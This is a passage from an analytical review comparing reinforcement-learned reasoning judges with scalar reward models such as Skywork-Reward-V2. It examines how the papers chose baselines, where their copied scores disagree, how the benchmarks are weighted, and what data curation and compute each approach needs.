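| DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ArmoRM-8B, InternLM2-20B, Nemotron-4-340B, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | CLoud-27B, DeepSeek-PairRM-27B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two others | public models copied, Gemma-based ones run by the team |
| RM-R1 (May 2025) | nine, the strongest being INF-ORM-70B | Skywork-Critic-70B, Self-Taught Evaluator, JudgeLRM, DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B | run if public, otherwise copied; rows not marked |
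| J1 (May 2025) | ArmoRM-8B, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, all on PPE only | EvalPlanner, DeepSeek-GRM | Llama, GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions | all scalar scores copied |
| BR-RM (October 2025) | the same nine as RM-R1 | RM-R1, J1, RRM, EvalPlanner and others | the same four as RM-R1 | mostly copied; RRM-32B and Self-Taught Evaluator run by the team |
| F/S-RM (2026) | ten, including two from Skywork-Reward-V2 | RM-R1, J1, BR-RM and others | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | scores largely match earlier tables |

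The main scalar rival in the RRM paper is also a 2024 Skywork model. JudgeLRM's rivals were mostly older supervised judges and prompted models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues show most clearly where their numbers come from, with published results in one block and their own runs in another. The sources of the numbers in RM-R1's table are harder to trace. Its row for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o lists 73.8 on RMB, but the appendix gives that score for the May version, so the row combines scores from two different models.

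The papers give mostly practical reasons for these choices. Chen and colleagues included only the best performers in each category for brevity, and Jiao and colleagues followed RM-R1's list. Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's training pairs to compare DPO and GRPO on the same data. On the remaining benchmarks, they compared J1 with EvalPlanner and general reasoning models and left out scalar models, because EvalPlanner had already beaten the other baselines.

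That last reason is weak. On PPE, the 70B EvalPlanner beats the 27B DeepSeek-BTRM by 0.4 points, while the 8B EvalPlanner scores 54.1, well below ArmoRM's 60.9 and also below the 55.5 of the Llama model it was trained from. Including scalar models would have changed the ranking on RewardBench, where INF-ORM's 95.1 beats J1-70B's 93.3, and ArmoRM's 90.4 beats J1-8B's 85.7. The claim in J1's abstract that it outperforms all existing models of its two sizes therefore holds, at best, among generative judges. On PPE, INF-ORM would still have ranked below J1-70B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 64.3 for it, five points lower.

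### Older bases and different data

| Scalar rival | Released | Base model | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | mid-2024 | InternLM2 20B | 2.4 million, private |
| ArmoRM-8B | mid-2024 | Llama 3 8B | 700,000 or 1 million, depending on the source |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | autumn 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 80,000 |
| INF-ORM-70B | late 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Skywork's pairs or close relatives |
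| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | April 2025 | Gemma 2 27B | 237,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | July 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 26 million |

Several of the nine scalar models are closely related, so a judge that beats all nine has beaten models trained on only a handful of datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used highly similar training data. They describe open reward models as stagnant since September 2024.

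The judges also had newer base models. RM-R1 builds on Qwen2.5 and on models that DeepSeek distilled in January 2025, while BR-RM and F/S-RM build on Qwen3, also from 2025. The 8B BR-RM averages 82.6 on RM-R1's three benchmarks, ahead of the 32B RM-R1 models. But Jiao and colleagues also trained three 8B versions without the full two-step procedure, and these average between 80.0 and 81.6, about level with those models. So most of the 8B judge's ability to compete with RM-R1 must come from something other than the new procedure. It may come from the Qwen3 base or from the training data, which adds HelpSteer3, a large human-labeled set, to sources much like RM-R1's.

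An older base model doesn't always make a reward model weaker, though. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the 8B model built on Llama 3.1, from 2024, scores 6.5 points higher on average than the one built on Qwen3, after training on the same pairs. Judges and baselines also differ in size. INF-ORM has more than twice as many parameters as the best RM-R1 model, whereas J1-70B is compared with no scalar model larger than 27B.

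The larger gap in the tables is the lack of a scalar model trained on the same base model and data as the judge. DeepSeek-BTRM comes close only because DeepSeek's team built it. Chen and colleagues trained a supervised version of RM-R1 that outputs only a verdict, but did not train a scalar version.

INF-ORM may not be a fair substitute for a scalar model trained on RM-R1's data. Its data came from the Skywork collection, as did about 54,000 of RM-R1's 72,000 pairs, but Chen and colleagues cleaned the collection before training RM-R1. They found that in roughly 30% of it, mostly mathematics and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a chat-formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked. A model could learn to spot the marker instead of the mistake. They dropped those pairs and added 18,000 others on mathematics and code. If INF-ORM trained on the uncleaned pairs, its training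 data was worse in the two domains that account for most of RM-R1's lead on RM-Bench. A scalar model trained on RM-R1's cleaned set would show how much of the lead comes from the data.

### Reasoning models that never trained as judges

DeepSeek released R1 and its smaller distilled models in January 2025, so by the time these papers appeared, anyone could download a model that reasoned at length and ask it which answer was better. If a reinforcement-learned judge owes its accuracy to judge training, it should beat such a model.

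Whitehouse and colleagues ran this test. Their table compares J1-70B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was not trained as a judge, and with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they say the other two models started from.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-distilled Llama-70B | J1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
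| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 |

On RM-Bench, J1 gains 13.2 points over the instruction-tuned model, but general distillation alone gains 11.3. On PPE Correctness, the gains are 7.2 and 5.4. So on the two benchmarks most favorable to reasoning judges, a model that had learned to reason about other things achieves most of J1's gain. The same is true of the 8B models on RM-Bench, where J1 gains 19.4 points and distillation alone gains 15.3.

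On PPE Preference, the three models are within half a point of each other. Training as a judge matters much more on RewardBench, where it accounts for about four fifths of J1's gain. On JudgeBench it accounts for all of the gain, because the distilled model does worse than the ordinary one. The gap is similar on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that test whether an answer obeys several constraints at once. But JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a verdict as correct only if it is right with the two answers in either order, and J1 was trained on both orders of every pair. Some of its advantage there probably comes from being more consistent across orders rather than better at identifying the correct answer.

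RM-R1's best model started from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B, but Chen and colleagues don't report how that model scores as a judge before reinforcement learning. On RM-Bench, the R1-distilled Llama scores 80.8, only 3.1 points below RM-R1's 83.9. The two models have different bases and sizes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of RM-R1's 13-point lead over INF-ORM could have existed before any judge training. Chen and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to write training examples, but compared the finished judge with weaker prompted models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

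The later papers have the same gap. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* cites Qwen3 models' ability to reason before answering as a reason for choosing them, but neither its main table nor BR-RM's includes a Qwen3 model without further training.

### Stronger rivals left out

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a much stronger scalar baseline than its predecessors, but later papers have used it unevenly. The revised RM-R1 includes no Skywork-Reward-V2 models in its tables, although it cites a paper posted after Skywork's in July 2025. BR-RM's omission is stranger, because Jiao and colleagues list the Skywork paper as a source of scores but copied only the figures for older models.

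Without Skywork-Reward-V2 among its baselines, the BR-RM paper concludes that scalar models reach a ceiling at INF-ORM's average of 78.8. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B averages 85.8 on the same three benchmarks. This scalar model is three months older than BR-RM, yet it beats the BR-RM judge of the same size by 3.2 points and the 14B one by 1.6, so the paper's claim to the best overall result is wrong.

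*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* does better by including the two Skywork models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which it notes share its own base. The larger F/S-RM judge scores 84.3 against 83.2 for its scalar counterpart, a lead of 1.1 points, compared with 4.6 over INF-ORM. Restricting the comparison to one family of base models makes sense for testing a method, but it does not support the paper's claim to state-of-the-art accuracy, since the Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B averages 89.7 on the same benchmarks.

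DeepSeek's table, which predates Skywork-Reward-V2, has a similar gap because it omits INF-ORM. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured INF-ORM's average across the four benchmarks DeepSeek used at 73.6, above the 72.8 that DeepSeek-GRM reaches with 32 guided votes, though INF-ORM is more than twice as large.

Leaving out baselines can also favor scalar reward models. The Skywork paper's main table omits general reasoning models and RRM-32B, which had been out for over a month when the paper appeared. General reasoning models appear only in a separate comparison on JudgeBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort, scores 86.2, higher than every Skywork model.

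### One model, several scores

A copied score is only as good as the first measurement, and for several rivals a second measurement came out quite different.

| Model | Benchmark | Score in a judge's paper | Judge's paper | Score in the Skywork paper | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | RMB | 60.2 | RM-R1 | 69.5 | how the team ran the model |
| INF-ORM-70B | RM-Bench | 70.9 | RM-R1 | 75.4 | mostly the weighting of domains |
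| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RM-Bench | 61.0 | RM-R1 | 74.5 | prompt or model version |
| GPT-4o | PPE Correctness | 57.6 | J1 | 67.1 | prompt or model version |
| DeepSeek-R1 | JudgeBench | 68.9 | J1 | 78.8 | weighting of categories, and prompt |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | 86.0 | DeepSeek-GRM | 88.5 | probably 32 votes instead of one |
| RM-R1-32B (Qwen-Instruct) | RewardBench | 91.4 | RM-R1 | 92.9 | probably an earlier version of the paper |

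The Skywork figures are higher in every row, for both judges and scalar models, so the difference doesn't seem to come from one group reporting lower scores for the other's models.

DeepSeek's table already lists the 60.2 on RMB as a published result. Chen and colleagues probably copied the figure in RM-R1 too, even though the model was public and their rule called for a fresh run. The gap seems to come from some detail of how each team ran this model, such as chat formatting or numerical precision. The model's version doesn't explain it, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the original at 69.5 and version 0.2 at 69.4. The scoring rule doesn't seem to explain it either, since the two papers put Skywork's smaller 8B model at 69.3 and 69.2.

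Replacing 60.2 with 69.5 cuts RM-R1's lead over Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the three-benchmark average from nearly 8 points to under 5. It also weakens a secondary argument by Chen and colleagues, that RM-R1 improves with size while in some scalar families the smaller model beats the larger. The smaller Skywork model's lead over the larger one falls from 3.7 points to 0.6.

Whether DeepSeek-GRM beats Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B depends on which paper the Skywork model's scores come from. In the DeepSeek paper, the Skywork model averages 66.9 across the four benchmarks, three points behind DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9. With the Skywork paper's scores, it averages 70.9, a point ahead. Skywork's team was measuring its own model, but it was an older one that the new series was supposed to beat.

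INF-ORM's RM-Bench scores in RM-R1 and the Skywork paper seem to differ mostly because the papers average differently. RM-R1 weights the four domains equally, whatever their size, while the later tables seem to weight every prompt equally. Weighting RM-R1's own domain figures by prompt raises INF-ORM from 70.9 to 73.9, ArmoRM from 67.7 to 69.3, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from 67.3 to 68.2. The Skywork paper reports 75.4, 69.2 and 68.5 for the same models, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports 73.8 for INF-ORM. If the later tables do weight by prompt, only about 1.5 points of INF-ORM's difference remain unexplained.

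RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM barely changes when both models' RM-Bench scores are weighted by prompt. INF-ORM rises from 70.9 to 75.4, and RM-R1, which is strongest in mathematics, rises from 83.9 to 88.2. The lead on RM-Bench therefore goes from 13.0 points in the original table to 12.8, and the lead on the three-benchmark average goes from 2.7 to 2.6. Replacing only INF-ORM's score would cut the average lead to 1.2 points, but the two models' scores would then be weighted differently.

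The later tables omit that adjustment. Both the Skywork paper and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* list RM-R1's unadjusted 83.9 next to scalar scores that apparently use the other weighting, which makes RM-R1 look more than four points worse than it should. The same mismatch probably makes Skywork-Reward-V2 look better than it should in the comparison with BR-RM above. For the older scalar models, changing the weighting shifts the three-benchmark average by at most about a point, so it would not close either gap.

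Prompted models' scores vary even more because they depend on the wording of the prompt. J1-70B leads GPT-4o by 15.3 points on PPE Correctness if GPT-4o scores 57.6, but by 5.8 if it scores 67.1. J1 copied the 57.6 from earlier work. Researchers tune a new judge's prompt and training together, but they often test the prompted baseline with whatever prompt an earlier team used.

Some errors are probably accidental. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists JudgeBench scores of 69.0 for DeepSeek-GRM and 56.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. RM-R1's table lists the same scores for the two models on RMB, which suggests that someone copied the wrong column. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* also includes these scores in the models' averages.

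### Two scoring rules in one column

The Skywork paper also lists J1-70B at 60.0 on JudgeBench, in the same column as INF-ORM at 70.2. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the scalar model is better. J1's 60.0 is position-consistent accuracy. Order can't affect a scalar model, so INF-ORM's 70.2 amounts to single-order accuracy.

J1 gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes with the order of the answers, whereas a scalar model that is equally unsure is still right about half the time. J1-70B averages about 70.8 across the two single orders but scores 60.0 when it must be right in both. Leaving ties aside, this gap means that its verdict changes with the order on roughly a fifth of the pairs. Teams that use J1 should know about this defect, but it isn't evidence that INF-ORM recognizes correct answers more often.

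Even 70.8 and 70.2 aren't strictly comparable, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues give JudgeBench's four categories equal weight, whereas J1's figure covers all the pairs together. DeepSeek-R1's average falls from 78.8 to 73.2 when its category scores are weighted by number of pairs instead of equally.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* repeats the mixed column and includes it in its averages, which are 79.7 for INF-ORM and 78.7 for J1-70B. Replacing J1-70B's 60.0 in that column with its average single-order score raises its overall average to 82.3, which puts it ahead of INF-ORM.

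## Scalar reward models trained on better data

Most of the scalar models that papers on judges use for comparison were trained on preference data from 2024, some of which was poor. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI tested how much the same design improves with better data. Their Skywork-Reward-V2 models have an ordinary numeric head and at most 8 billion parameters, and are trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B averages 91.9 on RM-R1's three benchmarks, while the best RM-R1 model, which is four times as large, averages 81.5.

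The team's earlier paper, *Skywork-Reward* (2024), had already argued that the quality of training data matters more than the quantity. In its tests, a Llama 3 model trained on 378,000 pairs beat two models trained on a public set of about 700,000. The final set had only 80,000 pairs, and a 27B model trained on it took first place on RewardBench with 93.8. But the updated version of that model gets only 42.1% on RM-Bench when the wrong answer has the fancier style, so training on the small set had not taught the model to ignore style.

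### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The initial data for Skywork-Reward-V2 consisted of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public collections. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. About 40% of the prompts are requests for information, 33% concern code, and 7.5% concern mathematics.

The team started with its old set of 80,000 pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked the labels using these notes, search engines and chatbots. They had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The pairs labeled by people formed a "gold" test set, and those labeled by language models formed a "silver" training set.

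The team then ran eight rounds. In each round, they trained a scalar model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set to get the probability p that it would choose correctly in each gold pair. They searched a pool of pairs with unverified labels for similar ones, taking more for gold pairs the model was likely to get wrong. They retrieved eight pairs for each gold pair with p of 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for every other. For example, they retrieved three pairs for p = 0.7 and one for p = 0.95.

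To relabel a new pair, the team looked up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them, with their human labels, into the prompt. Several language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, each judged the new pair repeatedly. The team combined the votes within each model, then across models. This stage produced about a million pairs.

The remaining pairs, about 39 million, went through automatic filters. The first filter kept a pair's existing label if the best scalar model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again, with human examples in the prompt. A second filter used another scalar model, trained only on gold pairs. It kept a pair if the label agreed with this gold model and with either the best scalar model or the language models. After filtering, 26 million pairs remained.

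When Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked samples of the result by hand, people agreed with the label on 86% of the kept pairs and with the reversal on 92% of the pairs whose labels the filters would reverse. An experimental version of the Llama model also trains on the 14 million discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, and averages 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version.

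### Where the improvement came from

The main ablation used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, and tracked the average benchmark score as first-stage data accumulated.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
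| The same, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more data without filtering it helped little. Unfiltered data added about two points over eight rounds, and another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not raise the model's score above its starting point. The team also trained a model on each of the popular public datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4 on seven benchmarks, and a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9.

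Beating the 2024 models took far fewer than 26 million pairs. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, had a higher average score than INF-ORM-70B. That is still four times as many pairs as RM-R1 used, but a small team could manage it if somebody can supply labels of the same quality.

Getting such labels seems to be the hard part. In an experiment limited to the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs added 0.9 points over their unaided labels. In a separate test of the annotation method, the starting score was 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, labels from those who also had the notes by 1.1, and labels from those with the full protocol and its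 tools by 3.2. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets alone produced differences of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise.

On objective questions, people without language-model tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, while language models shown human examples matched them 93% of the time. The comparison favors the combined method because people using such tools produced the gold labels. Even so, it suggests that the best labels needed both human judgment and language models.

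Another team's results support this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on the old 80,000 pairs and got 66.9 on RM-Bench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model on their new data and got 86.1. The two teams may have used different training settings, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 19-point gap.

Training on better pairs can also make a scalar model less swayed by style, so written reasoning is evidently not necessary for this. When the wrong answer has the fancier style, the Llama-based Skywork model scores 86.5, against 76.7 for the best RM-R1 model and 44.8 to 54.0 for INF-ORM, depending on how the domains are weighted.

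### The scores next to the judges'

The last row shows the language models that Skywork used for labeling, combined by voting into a single prompted judge.

| Model | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
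| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 26 million | 93.4 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 26 million | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1-32B (DeepSeek-distilled) | about 73,000 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | – | – |
| J1-70B | 22,000 | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Labeling models combined | none | 93.9 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 89.6 |

The Llama-based model beats RM-R1 and J1 in every column where they have a score. The Skywork scores seem to be weighted by prompt. Weighting RM-R1's RM-Bench score the same way raises it to 88.2 and cuts the Llama-based model's lead over RM-R1 on the three-benchmark average from 10.4 points to 8.9. The smaller lead is still more than three times RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM.

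On PPE Correctness, the test that most favored J1 over older scalar models, the 4B Skywork model scores 1.8 points higher than J1-70B. This lead is less secure, because the pointwise version of J1 matches Skywork's score at 74.8 when it averages 32 grades per answer, though it uses far more computation.

The widest gap is on RMB. In its best-of-N format, even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 68.8, compared with 65.9 for the better RM-R1 model. However, GPT-4 labeled RMB, and Skywork's training pairs consist largely of text written by language models and labeled partly by GPT-4o. Some of the gap may therefore reflect similar preferences in Skywork's training data and RMB's labels.

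On JudgeBench, the Llama-based scalar model beats OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort, on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) and narrowly in mathematics (89.3 to 87.5). It loses on reasoning puzzles (75.5 to 89.8) and coding (78.6 to 100). One might expect this pattern, because a model that scores an answer in one pass can use stored knowledge but cannot work through a long problem step by step.

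Another weakness appears in RewardBench 2's ties domain, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally correct answers. The Llama-based model gets 81.2, below INF-ORM's 86.2, and the Qwen3-8B version gets 72.9. The Bradley-Terry loss always favors a wider gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair, so more training on pairs with a winner doesn't necessarily teach a model when two answers deserve the same score.

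### Why the Llama version is so far ahead

The Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B models were trained on the same pairs, yet the Llama model scores 10.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 8.3 points higher on PPE Correctness. If the comparison with judges included only the Qwen versions, Skywork would still win clearly on RMB and PPE Preference, but on RM-Bench it would be level with J1-70B and behind RM-R1.

Llama models score higher than Qwen models only at the larger of the two sizes compared. The Llama-3.2-3B version averages 77.1 on seven benchmarks and the Qwen3-4B version 77.8, but at the next size up Llama gains 8.7 points and Qwen only 1.5. Gemma 2 improves about as much as Llama, from 74.0 at 2B to 82.8 at 9B, so Qwen3-8B may be unusual in gaining so little from its size.

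Mathematics doesn't explain the gap either. On RewardBench 2, the two 8B models score within a point of each other in mathematics, while Llama leads by 17.1 points on precise instructions. On RM-Bench, more than half of Llama's lead comes from pairs in which the wrong answer has the fancier style.

One possible cause is that the final runs used the same learning rate for every model, which may have suited some bases better than others. Another is data selection. The team's progress curves follow a preliminary Llama-3.1-8B model, and if the scalar models that picked and filtered the pairs had the same base, the data would be tailored to Llama's mistakes. Leakage of test items into the data could also contribute. No published experiment separates these causes.

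A gap of this size is not unusual. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing a different base model could improve a reward model's performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. When a judge and a scalar model are built on different bases, that difference alone could therefore produce a gap as large as many of the reported leads.

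### Paying for judgment in advance

Skywork's Llama-based model trained on more than 350 times as many pairs as RM-R1 and almost 1,200 times as many as J1, so its results don't show that a numeric head is a better design than written reasoning. Nobody has reported training a reasoning judge on the same 26 million pairs. On equal data, the generative design may rank answers better. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model from Llama-3.2-3B on one preference dataset and found that the generative model ranked answers significantly better.

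Much of the judging also happened before training. In effect, the team had large language models and people judge pairs once, then trained a small model to reproduce the verdicts with little compute, so its success is partly due to language-model judges. The combined labeling models average 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the Llama-based model's 85.8. They lead by 6.2 points on PPE Correctness and 7.8 on JudgeBench but trail on the other five.

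*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* trains one model to judge either with a single token or after written reasoning. It allows a rough comparison of the two ways to use computation. Its 8B version has the same base model, Qwen3-8B, as one of the Skywork models.

| Model built on Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, one token | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
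| F/S-RM, written reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-V2, scalar | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Reasoning and the reinforcement learning behind it add an average of 6.6 points over the one-token judge, and Skywork's data adds 5.6. The data helps slightly more on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but on RM-Bench it adds only 2.3 points, while reasoning adds 7.9.

Improving the training data takes extra work once, before training, while a reasoning judge uses extra compute on every comparison. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* measured 0.117 seconds for a one-token judgment and 27 seconds for a reasoned one, a ratio of about 230. If a policy-training run needed 400,000 comparisons, made one at a time on a single GPU, the fast judge would take 13 hours and the reasoning judge 125 days. Letting the model reason only when it is unsure cuts the average time by 27% with no loss of accuracy,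 so most of the difference remains.

But Skywork used more GPUs for training, 64 H800s compared with four A100s for F/S-RM's reinforcement learning. One pass over 26 million pairs covers 52 million answers, and training on an answer takes about three times as much compute as scoring it. By that estimate, training the scalar model takes as much compute as 78 million fast comparisons, or about 340,000 reasoned ones at the measured ratio. Processing many judgments at once reduces the relative compute needed for reasoning, so the true break-even point is probably higher, and including the compute used for labeling would raise it further.

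The project used comparatively little human labor. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels cost roughly $8,000 to $82,000. Skywork has released the models, so other teams can use them without paying for this work again.

### Other scalar models, and who leads

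NVIDIA's results show that a scalar model can improve without millions of preference pairs. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and written human comments. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgments on specific principles, such as clarity or accuracy, and the researchers kept only the judgments on which the annotators agreed. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict "yes" or "no" for each answer and principle. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), which takes a single token to compute.

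This model scores 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scores 78.5 and 68.9. But the new model also receives a principle chosen to suit each part of the benchmark. When the principle is always "accuracy of information", its JudgeBench score falls to 70.9, so most of its gain over the Bradley-Terry model on that benchmark depends on the choice of principle.

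The same team used GRPO to train a reasoning judge on this data, starting from Qwen3-32B. It scores higher on both benchmarks, at 86.2 and 81.4, but takes over 10 seconds per task instead of less than 0.1. PrincipleBench, the team's own set of 487 human-labeled pairs, tests qualities such as relevance and lack of repetition as well as accuracy. All four scalar models score between 87.5 and 91.6 on it, compared with 83.8 for the reasoning judge and 73.9 for RM-R1. The order of the answers can't explain the reasoning judge's lower score, because it grades each answer separately. Wang and colleagues suspect that models first trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness.

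*PaTaRM* (2025) is more pessimistic, describing scalar models as highly data-hungry because its own Bradley-Terry model, built on Qwen3-8B and trained on a small curated set, did worse on RewardBench than a Skywork model. That Skywork model did poorly on RM-Bench, which suggests it dates from 2024. If so, it was trained on only 80,000 pairs, and the comparison is better evidence about the choice of pairs than about their number.

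Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that WorldPM, a 2025 study of scale in preference modeling, found that more data improved objective judgments but not subjective ones. Filtering the data seems to improve subjective judgments too. Skywork's 2025 model reached 77.3% agreement with human votes on PPE Preference, up from 62.2% for the second version of its 2024 model, with both built on Llama-3.1-8B.

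The next table compares the best scores of scalar reward models and reinforcement-learned judges published up to March 2026. It excludes Skywork's experimental version and scores that use voting.

| Benchmark | Best scalar model | Best reinforcement-learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 (Skywork-V2) | 93.3 (J1-70B) |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 (Skywork-V2) | 88.2 (F/S-RM-8B) |
| RMB | 86.4 (Skywork-V2) | about 75 (BR-RM-14B) |
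| PPE Preference | 77.3 (Skywork-V2) | 66.3 (J1-70B) |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 (Skywork-V2) | 72.9 (J1-70B) |
| JudgeBench, weighted by pair | 78.6 (Skywork-V2) | 81.4 (NVIDIA) |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 (NVIDIA) | 83.8 (NVIDIA) |

The PPE Correctness row omits RRM-32B because its score of 80.7 covers only three of the five parts. On RewardBench 2, Skywork scores 84.1, compared with 82.1 for LMUnit, the best generative model in the Skywork paper's table. LMUnit is a 72B model that grades answers against written criteria.

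Whether Skywork's experimental version or NVIDIA's judge leads on JudgeBench depends on how the scores are averaged. Skywork's model scores 81.7 when every pair counts equally, just above the judge, but the judge leads by 84.1 to 83.4 when the four categories count equally. Wang and colleagues also ran RM-R1 on JudgeBench and got 66.0, counting a pair as correct only if the verdict was right in both orders. The mean of RM-R1's four category scores is 70.6, far below the 78.8 that *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* lists for the same model.

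Skywork's own scores have not had a comparable check. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* and *Patterning in Practice* both list Skywork-V2 models, but use the original paper's figures. The size of the scalar lead in five of the table's seven rows therefore depends on one model, the Llama-based Skywork-V2, as measured by the team that trained it. Without it, scalar models would still lead on RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE, by smaller margins, but F/S-RM would lead on RM-Bench.

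## Reinforcement learning against supervised training on the same data

Skywork-V2 and the reasoning judges differ in base model, training data and size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A matched comparison fixes the base model and the preference pairs and changes only the training method. RM-R1, J1, DeepSeek-GRM, RRM and a fifth judge, ReasonGRM, each have at least one such comparison. In judges of 27 billion parameters or more, reinforcement learning adds between zero and about 1.5 points over good supervised training. J1 also has a comparison at 8 billion parameters, where the gain is nearly five points.

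### What has to stay the same

A reinforcement-learned judge's score combines three effects. The judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which might help however it was trained. Often it has also learned to imitate a stronger model's explanations, which teach it more about each pair than the label alone. The third effect is reinforcement learning itself, in which the judge practices on its own judgments and is rewarded for correct verdicts. Separating these effects would require training judges with and without each one, and none of the five papers covers every combination.

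Small differences in set-up can change scores as much as the effects being measured. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it scored 89.5 on RewardBench with a plain prompt and 90.8 with RM-R1's structured prompt, so the prompt alone added 1.3 points. No experiment can equalize computation at test time, because a judge that reasons writes hundreds of tokens where an answer-only judge writes one.

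### RM-R1: most of the gain comes before reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues trained several judges from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The answer-only judges learned by imitation to output just the verdict. The averages below are recomputed from the three scores; the paper gives 76.6 and 79.2 for the last two rows.

| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
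| Answer only | all | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then answer only | all | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | all | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Answer only | about 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Distillation | about 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |

With all the data, the full method beats answer-only training by 3.8 points on average: 0.5 on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. But distillation alone scores 1.7 points more than the answer-only judge trained on eight times as many pairs.

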